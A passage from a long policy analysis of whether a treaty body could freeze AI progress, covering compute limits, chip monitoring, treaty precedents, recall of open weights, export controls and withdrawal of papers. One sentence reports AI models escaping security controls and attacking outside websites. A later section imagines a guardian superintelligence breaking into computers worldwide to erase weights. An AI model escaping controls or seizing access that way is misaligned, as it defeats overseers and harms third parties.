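| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | The 2020 study listed in *GATE*; also Byrnes's GPT-2 breakdown | 13 | 16 |
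| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| None | Research stops | Never | Never |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed limit on compute ineffective within a couple of decades, and the faster ones would do so in less time than most treaties take to come into force.

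### Would the need really stay at C?

An attempt to stop all AI research would probably not keep the compute that builders need exactly constant. Builders could still combine published methods that nobody has yet tried together, which would reduce the compute they need somewhat even if all research did stop. Some researchers would also carry on in secret.

An imperfect freeze could still be worthwhile. If it slowed the yearly fall in required compute from 3× to 1.2×, it would take 38 years instead of 6.3 for 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough. The greater danger is a single large discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A freeze that stopped a thousand minor papers but let through one like that would have failed in an important way, and that paper would then be part of the existing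 stock.

A freeze on research also works much better alongside a limit on chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements, like the transformer, helped more at larger amounts of compute. Someone with a growing supply of chips could therefore keep getting more out of old ideas. Forethought counts this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute won't work.

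Limiting chips should in turn slow the research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If this remains true, people without big clusters will struggle to find another advance as important as the transformer, even if many of them ignore the ban.

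### The chips that nobody is watching

Existing chips are also a stock, and some people would prefer to control only new ones. They argue that chip production is growing so quickly that new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, and the old ones will hardly matter.

Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. If the world has 10 million H100s and the treaty body fails to find 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in less than eight months at half speed. If the world later has 100 million chips and the treaty body monitors all the new ones, the unmonitored share drops to 0.1%, but the hidden chips can still perform as many operations in the same time.

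They could finish it sooner if research continued. Leahy and Alfour, who work for the campaign group ControlAI, make a similar point against a ban on new data centres in the United States. Existing data centres would remain, and better algorithms would let them run increasingly powerful models.

Even so, chips are much easier to control than files. Nobody can copy an H100, and a large group of them uses a lot of electricity, so even a slightly incomplete search would be very useful. If the treaty body found 99.9% of the 10 million chips, the remaining 10,000 would need more than six years to perform 10²⁷ operations, and their owners would have to bring them together without anyone noticing. The same success rate was almost useless against 10,000 copies of a file. But if research kept cutting the number of operations needed threefold each year, after three years the 10,000 chips would need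 less than three months.

A treaty body could also destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them in place shortens the breakout time, which is how long an actor needs to build the banned thing after deciding to break a ban. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the existing chips and the factories that make them were gone. They still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, so that people can continue using today's AI.

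### What three treaties did about existing stocks

Governments have faced the same choice with other dangerous goods, and they have not always agreed on what to do with the existing stock.

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, mainly plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Two years later, the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate one, but left open whether it should cover material that countries already had. The United States, Russia, Britain and France want to ban only future production. Pakistan objects that this would lock in India's larger stockpile, and since 2009 it has used the conference's consensus rule to block the talks.

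A freeze on training large AI models could cause a similar quarrel because the companies and countries with the best closed models would keep their lead over everyone else. The comparison doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can have a complete copy of a public model, while Pakistan can't use India's plutonium. A freeze on new open models would leave all of their users with the same files.

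Inspectors can also weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records. Theft reduces the stock, whereas a thief can copy a weights file and leave the original in place. If inspectors overlooked 0.1% of a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, the missing tonne would be enough for about 40 bombs, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule of thumb of 25 kg each. But its owner couldn't copy it to make more, as they could with a weights file.

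The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer to a pure freeze. It restricts the production and trade of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and foam. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty did not require anyone to hand in an old refrigerator, and old equipment has leaked CFCs ever since.

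This was a tolerable compromise because CFCs do damage in proportion to their quantity, so stopping most of the gas prevents most of the harm. What remains eventually goes away, though slowly. CFC-11, one of the main types, stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. A dangerous AI model wouldn't disappear on its own, and one remaining copy could be enough for a determined builder with chips.

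The old CFCs also made it easier to hide illegal production. In the 1990s smugglers passed off newly made CFCs as recycled gas, which was still legal to trade. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They had to check whether old foam and equipment could explain the rise before they could conclude that somebody was producing the gas again. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Unaltered AI models would be easier to check, because inspectors could compare a file with a catalogue of known models to see whether it was new. A post-trained version of an old model would be harder, because they would have to decide whether somebody made it before or after the freeze.

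The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, went furthest by requiring members to destroy their existing stocks. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that they destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, although the original deadline was 2007 and the final extension ran out in 2012. Destruction took 26 years even though the stocks belonged to governments that had declared what they held and where.

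Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could verify only what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs in March 2017. A rollback of model weights would have the same weakness, and it would rely on declarations from thousands of private holders instead of eight governments.

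Inspectors also couldn't confirm the destruction of AI weights as they can with chemical weapons. An inspector who watches a shell go into a furnace knows that the world has one shell fewer, but watching someone wipe a drive shows only that this drive is empty. The owner may have copied the weights an hour earlier, and the wiped drive would give no sign of it.

People can, however, copy the knowledge of how to make sarin. The convention leaves that knowledge in libraries and with chemists. Governments instead restrict the ingredients and let inspectors into the factories that could turn them into weapons.

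## Can released model weights be destroyed or recalled?

A developer can take an open-weight model off its own page in minutes, but it can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. No developer seems to have managed to recall a popular model. Closed weights are much easier to destroy, because the developer knows where nearly all the copies are.

### How many copies there are, and how much space they need

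Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, passed one million models in September 2024 and two million about a year later. Most are small or are altered versions of a few popular models. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Casper and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

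Nobody knows how many people and companies hold copies of a model's weights, but the number is much lower than the number of downloads, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they restart. Even if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy on a new computer, gpt-oss-120B would gain about 3,000 copies a month.

The files are also easy to store. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the largest open models, with a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it needs

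2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

This is 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one pocket-sized drive. It even fits on the largest microSD cards, which hold 2 terabytes and are about the size of a fingernail.

The table shows the approximate file sizes of some well-known open models, how long each takes to download over a fast home connection (1 gigabit per second), and how many H100 chips are needed to hold it in memory.

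| Model | File size | Download time | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 65 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 1 |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 670 gigabytes | 1.5 hours | 9 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 1.4 terabytes | 3 hours | 18 |

The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored have slightly too little memory for Kimi K3. A user could still run the model by keeping part of it in ordinary computer memory, but it would be much slower. So although a large model is easy to hide, it is hard to run at full speed without equipment that an enforcer might be able to track.

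### Models that got away

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them. In early March 2023, about a week after the announcement, somebody posted them as a torrent on the forum 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular download script. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had already published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Copies of the weights stayed on the model-hosting site Hugging Face for years. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who wanted it.

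Closed weights can also leak through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral didn't force Hugging Face to take the model down, and people built new versions from it.

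WizardLM-2 is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing weights after releasing them. Microsoft researchers released the model in April 2024 and took it down about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and soon put them back online. Commercial services offered the largest version for many months, although Microsoft never released it again.

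There was a much stronger reason to recall the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the model's training data contained images of child sexual abuse. It advised people to stop, where feasible, distributing versions without added safety measures. Runway, one of the companies behind the model, deleted its official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explanation. Other users uploaded a replacement to the same site.

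These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the owners only deleted a page or sent some notices, and no police force searched anyone's computer for the files. The models were also popular, whereas an obscure model that its author deletes after a week may well vanish for good. But a guardian or treaty body would care most about the strongest models, which also get most of the downloads.

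### Taking models off websites and out of shops

A takedown at a hosting site makes a model harder to find, and most casual users will give up if the first few links don't work. But it doesn't remove copies on private drives, and anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generation models, banned models that imitate real people. Two months later the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A treaty body would need the cooperation of every large host, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and would still have to deal with copies shared by torrent.

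Governments can also act against the companies that run a model for paying customers. When Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of R1 and run them. A ban on commercial hosting would have more effect on the largest models. Few people own the 18 H100s needed to run a model like Kimi K3, so most users depend on a hosting company. Such a ban would restrict use of the model but leave the weights in circulation, and it would do little against a developer with a private cluster.

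To enforce any of this, inspectors have to recognise the model. Exact copies are easy to recognise because their hash, a short code computed from the file, matches the original's. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and any post-training changes many numbers.

Inspectors could instead compare the weights, which usually remain close to the original's after light post-training. They could also test for unusual behaviour that a copy would share with the original. In 2024 a Chinese team accused some Stanford students of copying its model, partly because the students' model could read ancient characters from bamboo slips. The team had scanned and labelled the slips to train its own model and had never published the data. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

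Both methods require inspectors to have the file or at least be able to query the model. An encrypted copy looks like random data. A distilled model is even harder to trace, because it doesn't need to contain any of the original model's weights.

### Orders to delete and recall

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies destroy models that they built with improperly obtained data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures. In a 2022 settlement, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with children's data. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by also making the chain tell other companies to delete the images they had received from it and any algorithms they had made from them.

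These orders can work because the FTC knows which company has the model, can fine it for disobeying and doesn't need to find anyone else. Rite Aid could at least list the businesses it had dealt with, but OpenAI can't contact everyone who has gpt-oss-120B.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, which seems closer to the power a treaty body would want. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act defines the recall of an AI system by its aim, as any measure meant to get the system back from its users or disable it. A provider of open weights might therefore satisfy the Commission by deleting its download page and writing to its known customers, even if thousands of copies kept running.

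*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with repairs. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but an update to an open model works only if the people who build on the model choose to install the update. Someone who wants the dangerous version would keep it.

### Export controls

Export controls are designed to stop things from leaving a country, so they do little once a file is available everywhere. US law largely reflects this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains in a discussion of biological research that US export rules exclude "published" information as long as it is generally available to the public. A company's secrets usually remain subject to control.

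In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same distinction to AI. Its rule restricted exports of the weights of some powerful closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, not models whose weights were public. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the rule. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* that a new chip regulation had formally revoked the rule.

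The United States has acted much more forcefully against closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, according to Lawfare. A similar order to OpenAI could not have shut down gpt-oss-120B, because anyone who has downloaded its weights can run it without OpenAI.

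### China's draft controls

China is now the main source of strong open-weight models, so its export policy could affect the stock of publicly available models more than US policy could. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

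The licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and architecture of top models. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would qualify if it used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. Kimi K3 has enough parameters to qualify.

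China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Akin reads this exemption as covering every AI entry on the list, including those China wants to prohibit outright, such as some tools for generating malicious code. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that users abroad who already have Chinese models wouldn't have to give them up.

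Developers could also continue to publish weights, at least in principle. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source AI, so exports could proceed once registered. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners send questions to a model that stays in China would not.

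Oddly, a company might therefore need a full licence to install its model for a single foreign cloud provider, but only a quick registration to release the weights to the whole world. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks it is unclear what the quick registration would mean in practice.

A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. The technology site IT之家, in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, relayed a state-media account's claim that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open releases within the first week. Alibaba, however, released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft may have contributed to this decision, but Alibaba also earns more if customers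 have to pay for access.

The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the rules were apparently not final by early December. Akin still called their scope unsettled on 20 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, calls them a consultation draft, though the firm seems to have written it before the deadline. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't cutting off its open models now but is making clear that it can. Nothing in the draft amounts to a rollback, but if she is right, China is preparing the means for a freeze.

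### Should developers keep publishing weights?

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but no one can undo the release. The 2026 debate over open weights is therefore mostly about future releases.

The most concrete reason to restrict releases is that criminals use them. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, expects models' hacking skills, and soon their biological skills, to become good enough to do real harm. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. This may be a better safeguard than training models to refuse harmful requests, because users can remove the refusals with further training. But Xiaojian Li, founder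 of the safety company Fangcun AI, says that no current method removes the risk completely.

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued against open weights on the grounds that free models would destroy the investment needed to build better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the extra money. It cites Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does and became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. This seems a good answer to the economic worry, but anyone with a blocking mandate might hope that Ball is right, because less investment would slow progress towards a rival.

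Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world's universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a strong objection to the United States acting alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that also binds China.

The June order against Anthropic gave customers another reason to want their own copies. According to Lawfare, even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". That control benefits businesses but makes it harder for an enforcer to recall or destroy the weights. Shivam writes that Nvidia is organising alliances to develop and secure open models, and notes that wider use of such models would help Nvidia sell chips.

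Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would require their developers to reduce risks, as developers of closed models should. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, want stricter limits for open models before release, because the developer can't add safeguards afterwards.

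Their framework leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That may be fair for today's models, but anyone carrying out a blocking mandate also has to consider what people might build with the weights later. Most of this dispute is about hackers, markets and China, and hardly addresses that question.

### The strictest ban on owning a file

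No government has tried to confiscate an AI model from the general public, but most have tried to eliminate images of child sexual abuse. Possession is a crime in most countries, almost nobody defends it, and police and technology companies put far more effort into finding these images than into finding any other kind of file.

The ban worked best before the internet. The US Justice Department says that law enforcement had nearly eradicated the trade in the United States by the mid-1980s, when people had to copy photographs and magazines physically. Digital copies brought it back on a much larger scale.

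Since 2009 companies have used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, to recognise known images of child sexual abuse even after small changes such as resizing. American companies must report the abuse material they find, and in 2024 the US clearing house for these reports received 20.5 million. That year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed abuse material in over 290,000 reports. British police arrest hundreds of suspects every month.

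All this makes the images much harder to find by accident and risky to keep, and it has led the police to many children in danger, but the images haven't disappeared. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a man who possessed pictures of a woman's abuse as a child owed her, which was difficult because thousands of other people had them too.

The effort is still worthwhile, since each image removed spares the victim some harm. A rollback of weights would have to be more complete if a single surviving copy could help someone build a rival. It would also have far less public support, because millions of people use open models for ordinary work and many would see no reason to give them up.

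Large models are in one respect easier to control than illegal images, because they are useless without large computers, while anyone can view a picture on a phone. Small models don't need such computers, and Britain has moved to treat some of them like abuse images. In February 2025 its government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce such images, with up to five years in prison. This would ban owning certain weights but leave general-purpose models alone.

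### Closed weights

A closed model may run in many data centres at once, but its developer can remove or change every official copy. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after an update made it too flattering.

The large size of weight files helps protect a secret model, though it does little to stop people from downloading a public one. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a thief could take only 1 megabit per second without setting off an alarm, stealing a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about 130 days.

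A treaty body would have a realistic chance of destroying a closed model if it acted before anyone stole or leaked the weights. Inspectors could check the company's records of where it had stored the weights and watch staff delete them. They would have to trust that there was no secret backup, but only a few people at a few companies could keep one. They would also have to overcome some resistance, since Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible interests.

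Destroying a model's weights might not achieve much by itself, because its developer would still have the data, code, staff and chips and could train a similar model within months. Even with a ban on new training, deletion would matter mainly for models that are dangerous to run.

### What could a superintelligence reach?

A guardian AI could try to break into every connected computer and erase the weights. Existing models have some of the necessary skills. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at this, and could work on millions of machines at once.

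Companies and governments have remotely deleted files from other people's devices on a small scale. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindle readers because the seller had no right to the book. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a spying program called PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers, with a court's permission but without asking the owners. Amazon could do this because it controlled the Kindles, and the FBI could because PlugX contained a command to delete itself. Weights contain no such command, so a guardian would have to gain access to each computer itself or take over the companies that send out software updates.

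The guardian would also have to catch nearly everyone by surprise. Once news of the first deletions spread, people would unplug their drives or hide copies under other names. Even announcing a recall in advance would probably prompt many people to download the models while they could. The guardian would then face the problem of the last copy, with only the most determined owners left.

No program can erase an unplugged drive in a drawer. The guardian could send police or robots to search homes, or it could wait. The weights do nothing until somebody connects the drive to a computer that can run them, and if the guardian controlled all online computers, it could delete the file then. To avoid this, the owner would need a powerful offline computer. Running Kimi K3 at full speed would take about 18 H100s, which together use roughly as much electricity as 18 homes. A guardian that tracked chips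 could find them without knowing about the drive.

It would still miss a small model on an old gaming computer in a cellar, or Kimi K3 running very slowly on a second-hand server with enough ordinary memory. To stop these too, the guardian would have to know what was in every cellar. It would have little reason to look, because one hidden machine running today's open models would bring its owner hardly any closer to a superintelligence.

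## Can published papers and code be withdrawn?

No government seems to have made a widely read scientific result secret again. Several have delayed the publication of new results, and a few have recalled a document when they knew who held the copies. The machine-learning literature would be much harder to withdraw, because computers all over the world hold copies of it and language models can restate much of it on request.

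### Nuclear secrets

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others in the United States withheld several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history in which German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the graphite paper may have delayed the German programme considerably.

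The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this habit into law. It created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. But the government had already published the Smyth Report, its own account of the bomb project, in August 1945, and could not take it back.

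Later attempts to keep the physics secret had mixed results. In 1950 officials persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb, which was possible because the magazine was still printing the issue. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, which paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. After three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently judged credible, though they didn't have to build the weapon or find the material for it.

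The best-known court case began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. He researched the article for six months, visiting weapons facilities and interviewing government employees. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine from printing it. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner.

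The magazine argued that the information was already public. Warren disagreed, partly because Morland had needed skill to recognise which facts mattered and to combine them. Language models make his point more important, because they can search and combine thousands of papers for somebody who lacks that skill.

During the injunction, which lasted about six months, a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, because the government had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at a government laboratory complained in a letter that officials had confirmed in court that Morland's design was essentially right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. According to MTSU's online encyclopedia of free-speech law, the government classified the letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. In September another newspaper published a letter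 by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out his own design as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article came out in November.

A treaty body that tried to withdraw AI papers would reveal which ones are important. It would have to send websites and libraries a list of papers to remove, and anyone who wanted to build a rival AI could use that list as a reading guide. The body could hide the important papers by also withdrawing thousands of harmless ones, but this would do far more damage to ordinary science.

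Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped keep the number low. It probably did, but the Nth Country Experiment is a reason to think that controls on plutonium and enriched uranium mattered more.

### Encryption code and bird flu

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

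US export controls on encryption software didn't apply to printed books, so MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting published encryption code.

Biologists faced the problem in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers back, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) found no quick way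 to give the full papers only to the scientists who needed them. The board changed its mind in March after the researchers revised their manuscripts, and both papers had appeared by the end of June, after a delay of about half a year.

### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the most thorough attempt to get rid of a dangerous object. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and by 1984 only two laboratories in the world officially held the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, whose collection later moved to Siberia. The WHO's advisers recommended destroying both collections, but its member countries have repeatedly put this off, mostly to allow more research on vaccines and drugs.

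Even the count of two laboratories was wrong. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

Scientists wanted a permanent record of the smallpox virus before destroying it, so they sequenced its genome and published it in the early 1990s. The record was supposed to make the stored vials of virus unnecessary for research, but it also made destroying them less useful, since anyone could read the full sequence.

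For some time this worry seemed theoretical. Then a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta used the published genome and DNA bought from a company to recreate horsepox, a virus related to smallpox. Horsepox has probably died out in nature and isn't known to be dangerous to people. Evans hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and published the work in 2018. Critics thought the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. The WHO's advisers had already concluded in 2015 that advances in making DNA meant nobody could ever rule out the disease's return.

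Destroying the vials would still prevent accidents and theft. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, worked in a building in Birmingham, England, that also housed a smallpox laboratory. But destroying the vials would no longer ensure that the virus was gone.

Governments therefore try to stop people from turning the description into a virus. WHO rules forbid anyone to synthesise smallpox, and many companies that sell DNA check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Not every company does this, so some dangerous orders could get through. These controls are a form of denial of use, similar to rationing chips while AI papers remain public.

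For AI, the weights are like the virus and the papers are like its genome. If an enforcer somehow erased every copy of gpt-oss-120B, a company with the published methods, suitable data and thousands of chips could train a similar model within weeks. Someone with 16 H100s running at half speed would need about 20 years. Destroying the weights would therefore hurt people without many chips but have little effect on builders who can afford a large training run.

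### Where the AI literature is

Stanford University's AI Index counted more than 242,000 AI publications in 2023 alone. If the average paper takes up two megabytes, which is only a guess, that year's output comes to

242,000 × 2 megabytes ≈ 480 gigabytes

This is about a third the size of Kimi K3's weights, and it would be much smaller without the pictures. A private collector could keep decades of AI research on a few pocket-sized drives.

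Many of these papers appear first on arXiv, a free website for research papers that also lets people download its collection in bulk. An author can withdraw a paper there, but the site keeps the earlier versions available. Sci-Hub, a pirate library, offers more than 80 million papers, including paywalled ones, despite losing lawsuits to publishers. Volunteers also share copies of its collection as torrents.

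Archivists have taken steps to preserve code. In 2020 GitHub copied 21 terabytes of public software onto film and stored the reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic, hoping they would last a thousand years. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive based in France, has collected billions of source files.

The essential code for a language model is also short. Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, has about 600 lines. Many programmers could write something similar from memory, so deleting it from every archive would achieve little. The code that trains a frontier model on thousands of chips is much longer and harder to replace, but leading companies have mostly kept theirs private.

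### Can people rebuild a system from its paper?

Old papers are dangerous only if people can use them. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). When he wrote to authors with questions, he reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors replied and only 4% of the others. The authors who replied may also have written clearer papers, but the gap is so large that their answers probably helped, perhaps by supplying tacit knowledge that the papers left out.

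AI agents were worse at this work at first. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference from scratch by understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped split the work into 8,316 individually graded tasks. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, so they couldn't quickly reproduce the work from the papers alone either.

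*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that simple agents of that period gained little after their first hour of work. The study used a lighter version of the test, which grades the code without running it, so its scores are weaker evidence of whether the results would hold up.

These results are now out of date. The NeurIPS authors rejected the agents' research in 2026, but the agents still did all the engineering, and following a published method is mostly engineering. The same papers are therefore becoming more useful each year, because turning them into working programs takes less skill.

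Sometimes one good idea from a paper is enough for others to reproduce its central result. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained R1 but did not release the training code or data. Within days, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had reproduced the central effect for about $30, in a tiny model that played a number game. The model was far less capable than R1, but the result confirmed that the method worked, and anyone with more chips could try it on a larger model.

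### Models trained on the papers

Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, including research papers and code. Someone who had never seen the 2017 transformer paper could ask an open-weight model to explain the design and write a program that trains a transformer. If the program failed, the model could help fix it.

A model doesn't contain an exact copy of most of what it trained on. It can get details wrong, especially about obscure papers, and it has no information about work published after its training unless somebody supplies it. Models are more likely to memorise text word for word if it appears in many places online. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. The most influential AI methods appear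 in countless tutorials, lecture notes and programs, so a model can explain them without having memorised the original papers.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the machine-learning literature a model could restore if the papers disappeared. It could almost certainly restore the standard methods, and people could check a reconstructed method by running it. If an enforcer withdrew every paper but left gpt-oss-120B in circulation, anyone could still copy the 65-gigabyte model and use it as a tutor.

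Developers could leave sensitive papers out of the training data of future models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted a substantial amount of further training intended to teach them the subject, but they could still use the information if somebody put it in the question. Filtering therefore works only if users can't find the papers, and even if the papers were withdrawn, users could ask an unfiltered model about them. Filtering out AI research would also harm a model's useful abilities more than filtering out a narrow area of biology, because much of the same material teaches a model to program.

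### Are code and weights speech?

American law matters here because GitHub, Hugging Face and arXiv are based in the United States. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts have had to decide whether it covers software.

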